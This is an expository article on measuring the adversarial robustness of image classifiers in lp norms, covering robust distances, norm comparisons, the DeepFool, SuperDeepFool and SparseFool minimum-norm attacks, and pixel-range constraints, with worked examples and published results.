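# Measuring the adversarial robustness of image classifiers in lp norms beyond l2

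## Robustness as a distance, and how the norm enters it

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Its adversarial robustness is the degree to which its answer stays the same under small changes to the image that are deliberately chosen to change that answer. The subject drew wide attention after 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that barely visible changes could flip the decision of a deep neural network that otherwise performed close to human level. Robustness is often measured as a distance, which is the size of the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier give a different answer.

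The familiar measure of a change's size is its Euclidean length, or l2 norm, which belongs to a family called the lp norms. The choice of norm affects the measured robustness, the change that attains it, and sometimes whether the classifier is judged robust.

### The robust distance

A computer represents an image as a list x of d numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, has input dimension d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. The classifier turns x into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where this margin is zero for the highest-scoring rival, so two classes tie for first place.

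A perturbation δ is a vector of d numbers that someone adds to x. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, define the smallest one for every norm at once. In slightly different notation, the lp robust distance is

r_p(x) = the minimum of ‖δ‖_p over all δ for which the classifier predicts a different class at x + δ than at x.

Robustness at an image is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. A tie between classes counts as a change of class, so that the minimum distance exists. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had earlier given the same definition for l2 and summarised a classifier by the average distance over all images.

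The norm itself, for any p from 1 upwards, is

‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p),

and for p = ∞ it is the largest absolute entry of δ. Below p = 1 the formula stops being a norm, because going from A to C by way of B can come out shorter than going directly. The attack literature also has an "l0 norm", the number of entries that change, which is not a norm either.

### What each norm counts as small

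The lp ball of radius ε is the set of all perturbations whose lp norm is at most ε. For an image with two pixels, it is a diamond with its corners on the axes for p = 1, a disc for p = 2, and a square with sides parallel to the axes for p = ∞. The boundaries of all three shapes meet at four points, where one pixel changes by ε and the other doesn't change. If both pixels change equally, each can change by at most ε/2 in the diamond, about 0.71ε in the disc and ε in the square. With d pixels, these limits become ε/d, ε/√d and ε. The limit for p = ∞ is therefore d times the limit for p = 1, a very large gap for real images.

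A budget is the largest perturbation size that a test allows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the customary budgets for CIFAR-10 as 12 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l∞. Raising all 3,072 entries of an image by 1/255, one brightness step at 8 bits, makes a change that no viewer would notice. Its l1 length is 12.05, just over the budget, but its l2 length is 0.22, under half the budget, and its l∞ length is one eighth of the budget. If only one entry changes, by 0.5, the length is 0.5 in every norm, which is 4% of the l1 budget, all of the l2 budget and about sixteen times the l∞ budget. The l1 budget therefore allows large changes to a few entries, the l∞ budget allows faint changes to all of them, and the l2 budget lies between the two.

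Franceschi and colleagues point out that Euclidean (l2) length, unlike the other lp lengths, stays the same under any rotation of the coordinate axes. The other lengths depend on the axes used to represent the image, which are the individual pixel values. An l1 or l∞ distance therefore depends on both how strong the classifier's sensitivity is and how it is spread over pixels.

### From distances to robust accuracy, and the two kinds of bound

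Once every test image has a distance, robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images that the classifier gets right and whose distance exceeds ε. If a classifier gets four of five images right, at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, its robust accuracy is 40% at ε = 0.5 and 20% at ε = 1. The misclassified image counts as a failure at every budget, including zero. Scionis and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest input with a wrong label, which is already zero for a misclassified image. r_p(x) refers only to the predicted label, so the definition of robust accuracy must also require that the image is classified correctly. A plot of robust accuracy against ε is called a robustness curve. The curves of two classifiers can cross, so comparing them at one budget may not show which is better.

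Researchers can rarely compute this distance exactly for a deep network. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) cites a proof that the exact problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), so no known method solves every case quickly. Researchers instead compute upper and lower bounds on the distance.

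Attacks give an upper bound on the distance. A minimum-norm attack is an algorithm that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the true distance cannot be larger than the length of any such perturbation it finds. A poor attack returns long perturbations and so makes the classifier look more robust than it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) repeats the caution that a failed search does not prove robustness, because the search may have missed a better perturbation. Scionis and colleagues run a pool of attacks and keep the smallest distance for each image. The result is still an upper bound, at least as tight as that of any single attack in the pool, but attacks alone cannot show how far it is from the true distance.

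A certificate is a proof that no perturbation under a stated size changes the class, so that size is a lower bound on the true distance. Many methods get this proof by solving an easier, conservative relaxation of the problem, and the radius they prove can be much smaller than the true distance.

Both bounds also apply to accuracy. If an attack succeeds on a fraction E of the images, at most 1 − E of them can be robust, and at least the fraction that a verifier proves robust must be. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) gives both bounds. For example, if attacks break 45% of images and proofs cover 30%, true robust accuracy is between 30% and 55%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack (a fixed sequence of four attacks), and the second can never be lower than the first. Some other methods estimate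 the distance statistically from samples, but the estimate may be above or below the true value, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### The linear classifier, where the bounds meet

For a linear classifier, we can calculate the distance exactly in every norm. With two classes, the margin between them is f(x) = w·x + b, where w has one weight per entry of the image. The classifier predicts the first class where f is positive and the second where it is negative.

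A perturbation changes f by exactly w·δ. To reach the boundary it has to cancel the whole margin, so every perturbation that changes the class satisfies |w·δ| ≥ |f(x)|. The question is how much a perturbation of a given length can change the score, and Hölder's inequality supplies the limit:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The number q is the dual exponent of p, which equals ∞, 3, 2 and 1 when p is 1, 1.5, 2 and ∞ respectively. Together, the two inequalities give the certificate ‖δ‖_p ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, which holds for every perturbation δ that changes the class.

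It remains to find a perturbation that is no longer than this. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, set

δ_i = −f(x) · sign(w_i) · |w_i|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^q.

Multiplying each entry by w_i and adding up gives w·δ = −f(x), so x + δ lies on the boundary. Its length follows from the identity (q − 1)p = q: the sum of the |δ_i|^p is |f(x)|^p times ‖w‖_q^q / ‖w‖_q^(pq), and the p-th root of that is |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q. Upper and lower bound coincide, and therefore

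r_p(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

For p = 2, the exponent q − 1 is 1 and the perturbation runs along w, perpendicular to the boundary. For p = ∞, the exponent is 0, so every entry with a nonzero weight moves by the same amount, |f(x)| / ‖w‖_1, and only the sign differs. The formula does not cover p = 1 directly. In that case, only the entry with the largest absolute weight moves, by |f(x)| / ‖w‖_∞. If several weights tie for the largest, any one of their entries can be the one that moves.

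Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove the result this way, using Hölder's inequality. Franceschi and colleagues use a geometric argument that may be easier to picture, in which an lp ball around the image grows until it first touches the boundary plane. The l∞ ball is a cube and touches the plane at a corner, where every coordinate has moved equally far. The l1 ball also touches it at a corner, but its corners lie on the axes, so only one coordinate has moved. For p between 1 and ∞, the ball has no corners, and the plane is tangent to it at a point where |δ_i|^(p−1) is proportional to |w_i|, which is the same rule as above because 1/(p − 1) = q − 1. The result is older than the literature on adversarial examples, and the proofs in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) take it from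 a 1997 paper by Melachrinoudis.

As an example with three entries, let w = (4, 2, 1), b = −0.1 and x = (0.1, 0.6, 0.5). Then f(x) = 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 2. The dual norms of w are 4 for q = ∞, the cube root of 73 (about 4.18) for q = 3, the square root of 21 (about 4.58) for q = 2, and 7 for q = 1. Dividing 2 by each of these gives distances of 0.5, 0.479, 0.436 and 0.286 for p = 1, 1.5, 2 and ∞. The table lists the four optimal perturbations and the length of each in all four norms.

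| Norm minimised | Perturbation | l1 length | l1.5 length | l2 length | l∞ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | (−0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| l1.5 | (−0.438, −0.110, −0.027) | 0.575 | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.438 |
| l2 | (−0.381, −0.190, −0.095) | 0.667 | 0.494 | 0.436 | 0.381 |
| l∞ | (−0.286, −0.286, −0.286) | 0.857 | 0.594 | 0.495 | 0.286 |

Each column has its minimum on the diagonal, as it should. The rows show how much an evaluator overestimates the distance by using a perturbation optimized for a different norm. The best l∞ perturbation still reaches the boundary, but its l1 norm is about 70% larger than the minimum l1 distance. The example doesn't limit pixel values, so the l1 perturbation can take the first entry to −0.4, which the box constraint on real images would forbid.

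### Smaller numbers at larger p

The distances in the example fall as p rises. For any classifier, linear or not, they never increase with p, because the lp length of a fixed vector never does, as any row of the table illustrates. For instance, the smallest perturbation in l2 that changes the class has an l∞ length no greater than its l2 length. The l∞ distance is the minimum l∞ length over all perturbations that change the class, so it cannot be larger than the l2 distance.

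Distances in different norms are therefore not directly comparable. In the example, the l∞ distance of 0.286 and the l2 distance of 0.436 describe the same image and the same boundary, so the smaller l∞ figure does not mean that the classifier is more vulnerable to l∞ perturbations. A distance is meaningful only when compared with other distances in the same norm, or with a budget justified for that norm.

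One can still ask how far apart two norms may lie. The answer is a pair of inequalities. For l2 and l∞ they read

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √d ‖δ‖_∞,

and *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) states them together with the matching pair for l1 and l2, ‖δ‖_2 ≤ ‖δ‖_1 ≤ √d ‖δ‖_2. Equality on the left needs a vector with a single nonzero entry. On the right it needs one whose entries all have the same absolute value. For general p ≥ 2, *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) derives from Hölder's inequality that an lp ball of radius ε lies inside the l2 ball of radius ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p). With p = ∞ the factor is √d again. With p = 4 and CIFAR-10 images it is only 7.4.

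The robust distances satisfy the same inequalities, r_∞(x) ≤ r_2(x) ≤ √d · r_∞(x). For a linear classifier, the ratio r_2 / r_∞ equals ‖w‖_1 / ‖w‖_2, which measures how widely the weights are spread. The ratio is 1 when only one weight is nonzero and √d when all weights have equal magnitude. In the three-entry example it is 1.53, and the maximum is √3, or 1.73.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so a perturbation's l2 norm can be up to √3,072, or about 55.4, times its l∞ norm. A robustness guarantee can therefore weaken greatly when converted from one norm to the other. Suppose a classifier is provably robust at an image to every l2 perturbation up to 0.5. The largest l∞ ball inside that l2 ball has radius 0.5 / 55.4 = 0.009, or 2.3/255, well below the customary 8/255. Changing all 3,072 entries by 8/255 gives a perturbation of l2 norm 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. The l∞ ball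 of radius 8/255 doesn't contain the l2 ball either, because a perturbation of l2 norm 0.5 can change a single entry by 0.5. Each test covers perturbations that the other omits, so passing one does not imply passing the other.

The gap is wider for larger images. Scionis and colleagues use radii of 3.0 in l2 and 4/255 in l∞ for ImageNet, where d = 150,528. The largest l∞ ball that fits inside their l2 ball has radius 2.0/255, and the corners of their l∞ ball are at an l2 distance of 6.1 from its center.

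### Why early work chose l2 or l∞

The first papers used different norms, and Fawzi and colleagues review the reasons in an appendix to their 2015 paper. Szegedy and colleagues used l2. They divided the distance by √d and judged whether the result looked small enough, without deriving a threshold. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues preferred l∞ because an 8-bit image stores each entry in steps of 1/255, and a change smaller than one step should not alter what the image shows. They allowed much larger changes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Fawzi and colleagues also used l2, but set their threshold from the data, at one tenth of the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the opposite class.

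Goodfellow also compared the two norms directly. On MNIST, an l2 ball of radius 3.96 contains both a natural 3 and a natural 7, so it is too large to be a region in which the true class stays the same. An l∞ ball of radius 3.96/√d, about 0.14, blocked the earlier attempts to turn one digit into another. Fawzi and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair. By the inequality above, the l∞ ball lies inside the l2 ball, and its share of the l2 ball's volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension, so it naturally contains fewer images from a different true class.

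They propose to compare balls of equal volume. In high dimension, an l∞ ball of radius ε has the same volume as an l2 ball of radius about 0.48 ε√d, which would raise the l∞ radius in Goodfellow's comparison from 0.14 to roughly 0.3. They still think l∞ is probably the better choice for nearly binary images such as digits, but it may not be for other images. As a counterexample, they give a toy task with pictures of sports balls that differ from one another by less than 0.11 in every pixel. An l∞ ball of that radius around the basketball image contains the soccer ball image, but the l2 ball of equal volume does not. They conclude that the right norm depends on the application and that "there is no universal answer". By the same volume rule, an l∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would correspond to an l2 radius of about 0.84, so the customary l2 radius of 0.5 limits the attacker more strictly.

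Risse and colleagues instead measure scale from the data, using the distance between images of different classes. In their sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest such pair is 0.27 apart in l∞, 3.61 in l2 and 130.77 in l1. The customary budgets are 12%, 14% and 9% of those distances, so they are much better matched than the ball inclusions suggest. However, this agreement is specific to the dataset. The closest pair in l∞ is 0.88 apart on MNIST but only 0.07 apart on a set of German traffic signs, so an l∞ budget of 0.3 is reasonable for MNIST but impossible to meet on the traffic signs.

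## DeepFool: replacing the l2 step with an lp step

The formula r_p(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q is exact only for a linear classifier, and the boundary of a deep network is curved. Near any one image, however, the network's scores are nearly linear in the pixel values. An attacker can therefore compute the nearest boundary of the linear approximation, move there, and repeat from the new point. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned this procedure into a minimum-norm attack designed for l2. The paper also adapts the attack to other norms by changing two lines of the algorithm.

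### The algorithm in l2

Let c be the class that the network predicts for the original image x_0, and let f_k be the score of class k. DeepFool starts at x_0 and does the following at each point x_i.

1. For every rival class k, compute the score difference f'_k = f_k(x_i) − f_c(x_i) and its gradient w'_k = ∇f_k(x_i) − ∇f_c(x_i). While the network still predicts c, f'_k is negative and |f'_k| is the logit margin over class k.
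2. Approximate the score difference after a further change r by f'_k + w'_k·r. The set where this expression is zero is a plane, at l2 distance |f'_k| / ‖w'_k‖_2 from x_i.
3. Choose the class l whose plane is nearest.
4. Step to that plane by adding r_i = (|f'_l| / ‖w'_l‖_2²) w'_l.
5. Stop if the network now predicts a class other than c. Otherwise return to the first line with the new point.

The perturbation is the sum of the steps. The iteration often converges to a point on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the sum by 1.02 to push the image across. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm usually needed fewer than three iterations.

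The planes enclose a polyhedron in which the linear approximation still predicts c, and each step goes to the nearest face. For a linear classifier, the polyhedron is exact and the first step gives the minimum. With two classes, the algorithm is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function of many variables, which explains its speed. This also suggests a weakness, since DeepFool needs the zero closest to x_0 and Newton's method may find another.

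### The two lines that depend on the norm

The norm enters in the choice of class and in the step. For general p, with dual exponent q, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace these two lines by

l = the class k with the smallest |f'_k| / ‖w'_k‖_q,

r_i = (|f'_l| / ‖w'_l‖_q^q) · |w'_l|^(q−1) ⊙ sign(w'_l),

where the absolute value, power and sign apply to each entry separately and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Setting p = 2 gives back the original algorithm. For p = ∞, q is 1 and the lines become

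l = the class k with the smallest |f'_k| / ‖w'_k‖_1,

r_i = (|f'_l| / ‖w'_l‖_1) · sign(w'_l).

The step is the optimal perturbation of the linear case, with the gradient difference w'_l in place of the weights. Substituting it gives w'_l·r_i = |f'_l|, which cancels the negative f'_l, so the step reaches the plane. Its lp length is |f'_l| / ‖w'_l‖_q, and a footnote in the DeepFool paper points out that, by Hölder's inequality, no shorter step reaches the plane. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the same inequality for the reverse problem, in which the attacker fixes the perturbation's length and maximizes the change in score. The best direction is the same in both problems.

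DeepFool gives an lp step for every p ≥ 1, but at p = 1 the exponent q is infinite and the formula for r_i is undefined. The single-entry step from the linear case replaces it. On real images, this step often pushes pixel values outside the valid range, a problem that the later attack SparseFool addresses.

### The nearest class can change with p

It is tempting to run the l2 version once and convert the result to other norms. This fails even for a linear classifier. Suppose that an image has four entries and that two rivals, A and B, both trail the predicted class by a margin of 1. The gradient difference is (2, 0, 0, 0) for A and (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) for B. Dividing 1 by the dual norm gives these distances:

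| p | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.111 | A |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.556 | A |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.393 | B |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0.278 | B |

The order switches at p ≈ 2.36. The score of A depends strongly on one entry, so the smallest perturbation that reaches A changes that entry in every norm. The score of B depends weakly on all four entries, and changing all four together adds little to the norm when p is large.

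The l2 version moves toward A and returns (0.5, 0, 0, 0), whose l∞ length is 0.5. The true l∞ distance is 0.278, so an evaluator who measures the l2 result in l∞ overstates the distance by 80% and identifies the wrong class as nearest. No fixed conversion factor would correct this, because the l2 distance to A equals its l∞ distance, while the l2 distance to B is twice its l∞ distance. The algorithm has to choose the class again for each p, and in a deep network it does so at every iteration.

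### Average robustness and the 2015 results

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues summarise a network by its average robustness, the mean of ‖r̂(x)‖_2 / ‖x‖_2 over the test images, where r̂(x) is the perturbation DeepFool finds for image x. For p = ∞ they use the l∞ norm in both places, and the natural definition for any p is the mean of ‖r̂(x)‖_p / ‖x‖_p, with r̂(x) taken from the lp version of the attack.

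Changing the norm only in the numerator would distort the scale. A CIFAR-10 image with every entry at 0.5 has an l2 norm of 27.7 and an l∞ norm of 0.5, so dividing the l∞ norm of a perturbation by the l2 norm of the image would give a ratio 55 times smaller than dividing by the image's l∞ norm.

Even the consistent definition behaves differently from a plain distance. If every entry of that grey image changes by 8/255, the ratio is 0.063 in every norm. If a single entry changes by 0.5, the ratio is 0.018 in l2 and 1 in l∞. The normalised value can therefore rise with p, which a plain distance never does. It also depends on brightness, because the same perturbation gives twice the ratio on an image that is half as bright. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) ran the l2 and l∞ versions side by side and avoided these complications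 by averaging the lengths without normalising them.

The table gives the average robustness from the 2015 paper. It compares DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every entry by the same amount in a single step, and the slower optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues. Lower values mean the attack found shorter perturbations.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool, l2 | Fast gradient sign, l2 | Szegedy's method, l2 | DeepFool, l∞ | Fast gradient sign, l∞ |
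|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | – | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | – | – |

A perturbation with about 1/500 of the image's l2 norm was thus enough to change GoogLeNet's classification. On the Network in Network model, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while Szegedy's method took more than 50. These figures are now of historical interest, since the networks were undefended and later attacks give tighter upper bounds on the smallest perturbation needed.

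DeepFool tests its lp step only at p = ∞, on the four smaller networks, and compares it only with the fast gradient sign method. For every other p apart from 2, it gives the algebra but no experiments.

On the four networks with both results, the fast gradient sign method's perturbations are 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's in the l2 norm, but only 1.9 to 3 times as large in the l∞ norm. The l2 comparison puts the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage because the method changes every entry by the same magnitude, which gives a perturbation the largest l2 norm possible for its l∞ norm.

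### Why the result can be too long

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that the algorithm is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. For example, suppose a classifier takes images with two pixels, a and b, and predicts the first class where f(a, b) = 1 − a − b² is positive. The starting image is (0, 0.5), where f = 0.75.

The gradient there is (−1, −1), so the l2 step is (0.375, 0.375). At the new point, (0.375, 0.875), f is −0.14. The class has changed, so DeepFool stops with a perturbation of length 0.530, or 0.541 after multiplying by 1.02. This overshoots the boundary, and shrinking the perturbation until the classes tie reduces its length to 0.457. The direction is also slightly wrong, because it comes from the gradient at the starting image and the boundary has a different slope further along. The closest boundary point is (0.217, 0.885), at a distance of 0.442 from the starting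 image.

Having many classes adds another source of error. The class that looks nearest in the first linear approximation may have a boundary that curves away, and each later step minimises only its own length, not the total distance from x_0.

In practice the excess can be large. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared over 100 attack implementations, each limited to 2,000 passes through the network. Its optimality score is 100% for an attack that matches the smallest perturbation found by any attack on every image, and 0% for one that never succeeds in the relevant range. On five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them with defences, two libraries' versions of l2 DeepFool scored 40.6% and 32.3%, while the best l2 attack scored 92.9%. In l∞, DeepFool scored 46.8% and the best attack 97.6%.

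The gap between the two l2 versions shows that results depend on the implementation as well as the algorithm. DeepFool also leaves computation unused because it stops at its first success. The better l2 version made about 510 of its 2,000 permitted passes, and the l∞ version made about 260.

DeepFool overstates distances by a factor that varies between networks, so it may rank them incorrectly. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) compares a ResNet-18 trained with and without max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Max-pooling raised the median l2 distance found by DeepFool from 0.40 to 0.90, but the median found by the paper's own stronger attack rose only from 0.16 to 0.21.

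The 2015 paper reported the same problem with the fast gradient sign method, which exaggerated the benefit of a round of adversarial training. The problem also complicates the main finding of Mickisch and colleagues, that the boundary moves closer to the images as ordinary training proceeds. They saw the distance shrink in both l2 and l∞ and on three datasets, which makes the finding more credible. But they used DeepFool to measure both distances, so a change in the attack's error during training could explain part of the decrease.

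### SuperDeepFool and the perpendicular direction

SuperDeepFool (NeurIPS 2024) corrects the two faults in the two-pixel example. At the closest boundary point in l2, the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so it is parallel to the gradient at that point. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested DeepFool for this property by computing the cosine of the angle between its perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. The cosine is 1 when the two are parallel. They got 0.89 for a small LeNet but only 0.14 for a ResNet-18, which is an angle of about 82 degrees. On the ResNet-18, they could also shrink the perturbations by roughly 10% before the share of fooled images fell sharply.

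Their attack first runs DeepFool until the class changes, at a point x̃. It then computes the gradient difference w at x̃, between the new class and the original one, and replaces the perturbation by its projection on w:

x = x_0 + ((x̃ − x_0)·w / ‖w‖_2²) w.

If this point falls back into the original class, the attack runs DeepFool again from there. A final line search shrinks the perturbation until it only just changes the class.

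In the two-pixel example, w is proportional to (1, 1.75), and the projection turns the perturbation into (0.254, 0.444). Shrinking it to the boundary gives a length of 0.442, which matches the true minimum to three decimals.

The paper also tests other schedules on a small CIFAR-10 network, where DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.15. One DeepFool step followed by three projections gave 0.14, three DeepFool steps followed by one projection gave 0.11, and a full DeepFool run followed by one projection gave 0.10. It speculates that repeated projections undo progress towards the boundary.

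The improvement over DeepFool is much greater on larger networks. The table shows the median l2 length of the perturbations, with the average number of gradient computations in brackets. ALMA and FAB are two other minimum-norm attacks.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) | 0.10 (ALMA, 100) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) | 0.10 (ALMA, 100) |
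| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, ImageNet | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) | 0.81 (FAB, 900) |
| Verifiably robust network, MNIST | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) | 1.26 (ALMA, 1,000) |

SuperDeepFool's main advantage over the other modern attacks is that it needs less computation. Its perturbations are about as short as theirs, though ALMA found shorter ones on the MNIST network. These figures come from SuperDeepFool's developers, and neither Cinà and colleagues nor Scionis and colleagues included the attack in their comparisons.

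The result is still an upper bound, because being perpendicular is necessary but not sufficient for a minimum on a smooth boundary. If the two-pixel example starts from (0, 0), DeepFool steps to (1, 0), which lies on the boundary and in the perpendicular direction. The projection leaves that point unchanged at distance 1, although the boundary point (0.5, 0.707) is only 0.866 away. DeepFool's steps provably converge to the boundary under certain smoothness conditions, and repeated projections provably converge either to a perpendicular direction or to a perturbation of zero. These results don't guarantee convergence when the two are combined.

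### The counterpart in other norms

At the closest boundary point, the lp ball around the image touches the boundary's tangent plane without crossing it, so the perturbation r and the gradient w there must satisfy equality in Hölder's inequality, r·w = ‖r‖_p ‖w‖_q. This condition replaces the right angle between r and the tangent plane in l2, which has no special role when p is not 2.

The projection then has a direct generalisation. It should return the shortest perturbation in lp that lies on the plane through x̃ with normal w, and the same algebra as for the DeepFool step gives

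r_new = ((r·w) / ‖w‖_q^q) · |w|^(q−1) ⊙ sign(w), where r = x̃ − x_0.

The projected perturbation has lp length |r·w| / ‖w‖_q. By Hölder's inequality, this is at most ‖r‖_p, so the projection never lengthens the perturbation, as in l2.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suggest this approach in an appendix and write out the case p = ∞, where the new perturbation is (r·w / ‖w‖_1) · sign(w). Its direction depends only on the signs of the gradient entries. In the two-pixel example starting from (0, 0.5), the signs are the same at the image and at x̃, so the projection changes nothing, and the line search alone reduces the l∞ length from 0.375 to the true minimum of 0.323. A drawback of depending on signs is that when a gradient entry is close to zero, a tiny change in the network's slope can reverse the full movement of that pixel.

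On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the l∞ version of SuperDeepFool reduced the median l∞ length of the perturbations from DeepFool's 0.031 to 0.019 on one and from 0.043 to 0.027 on the other. FMN, the strongest competitor in that test, reached 0.024 and 0.035. At the customary budget of 8/255 (0.031), DeepFool finds adversarial perturbations for about half of the first network's images, whereas SuperDeepFool's median of 4.8/255 means that it finds them for well over half.

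Results from two networks are weak evidence, and the paper describes the extension to general lp norms as largely unexplored. The formula for r_new covers every p strictly between 1 and ∞, but the paper reports results only for p = 2 and p = ∞.

Recent evaluations still use DeepFool's distance formula even when they leave out the attack. Scionis and colleagues use seven attacks, none of which is DeepFool, but one of them, a minimum-norm version of projected gradient descent for l1, l2 and l∞, sets its starting radius with a first-order estimate that uses the dual norm of the gradient. It then shrinks the radius after each success and enlarges it after each failure, so it can correct errors in the starting radius caused by the linear approximation.

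## Attacks that keep pixels in range, for p = 1, 2, ∞ and values between

DeepFool's steps can take pixel values out of range, and an evaluator shouldn't count a perturbation that produces an invalid image. The box constraint requires every entry of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1, so the robust distance is the minimum over valid images.

Requiring pixels to stay in range only removes candidate perturbations, so the distance to the nearest adversarial example either stays the same or increases. A certificate computed without this constraint is therefore still a valid lower bound. An attack run without the constraint, however, may find a perturbation shorter than any that produces a valid adversarial image, and its length is then not an upper bound on the distance.

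### The linear example with limits

In the earlier linear classifier example, w = (4, 2, 1), x = (0.1, 0.6, 0.5) and f(x) = 2. All three weights are positive, so the attacker lowers f by lowering the entries of x. An entry's room, γ_i, is the distance it can move in the useful direction while staying in the pixel range. Here, the rooms are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. Using all of them lowers f by 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 2.1, slightly more than the 2 needed to reach the boundary. If b were 0.1 instead of −0.1, f would be positive for every valid image and the distance to the boundary would be infinite.

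In l1, the most efficient entry to move is the one with the largest weight, which removes 4 units of margin per unit of length. That entry reaches its limit after moving 0.1, which leaves a margin of 1.6. The second entry removes 2 units of margin per unit of length. It moves 0.6, its limit, and leaves a margin of 0.4, which the third entry removes by moving 0.4. The total length is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.1, compared with 0.5 without limits.

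In l∞, the length is t, the largest movement of any entry. Every other entry can also move by t without increasing the length, unless it reaches its limit first. When t is between 0.5 and 0.6, the first and third entries are at their limits and remove 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, while the second removes 2t. Solving 0.9 + 2t = 2 gives t = 0.55, compared with 0.286 without limits.

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, each entry moves by the smaller of γ_i and c · |w_i|^(1/(p−1)). The attacker raises the common factor c until the margin is zero. The exponent equals q − 1, so this is the earlier linear solution with each entry capped at γ_i.

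| Norm | Distance without limits | Distance with limits | Perturbation with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | (−0.1, −0.6, −0.4) |
| l1.5 | 0.479 | 0.825 | (−0.1, −0.6, −0.4) |
| l2 | 0.436 | 0.728 | (−0.1, −0.6, −0.4) |
| l∞ | 0.286 | 0.55 | (−0.1, −0.55, −0.5) |

When pixels must stay in range, the same perturbation is optimal for every p up to about 2.7, because the constraint leaves so few alternatives. Each norm had its own optimal perturbation without this constraint. The lp distances still fall as p rises.

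One shortcut is to compute the unlimited perturbation and then clip it, resetting every entry below 0 to 0 and every entry above 1 to 1, but the clipped perturbation can be too small to change the classification. In this example, clipping reduces the movement of the first entry to 0.1 in every norm, which leaves 37% of the original margin for l∞, 56% for l2 and 80% for l1. The l1 perturbation loses the most of its effect because it changes only the first entry.

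### SparseFool: one entry at a time

The same failure occurs in real networks. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) ran the l1 version of DeepFool on VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network. The attack fooled the network on almost 100% of images while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, or about 19 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Clipping the results to the valid pixel range lowered the success rate to 13%. Clipping after every step didn't help either. The linear example suggests why. Its first entry still has the largest weight after reaching its limit, so the next l1 step selects it again and clipping undoes the change.

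SparseFool keeps a list of entries that it has already used. Given a plane that approximates the boundary, its inner solver does the following.

1. Select the entry with the largest absolute weight that is not on the list.
2. Move that entry as far as it would have to go to reach the plane alone.
3. Clip it to the valid range.
4. If the image is still short of the plane, add the entry to the list and repeat.

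On the linear example, this procedure moves the three entries by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, which is the optimal l1 perturbation. The procedure is optimal for any plane that a valid image can reach, because among the entries that can still move, it always changes the one that removes the most margin per unit of l1 length.

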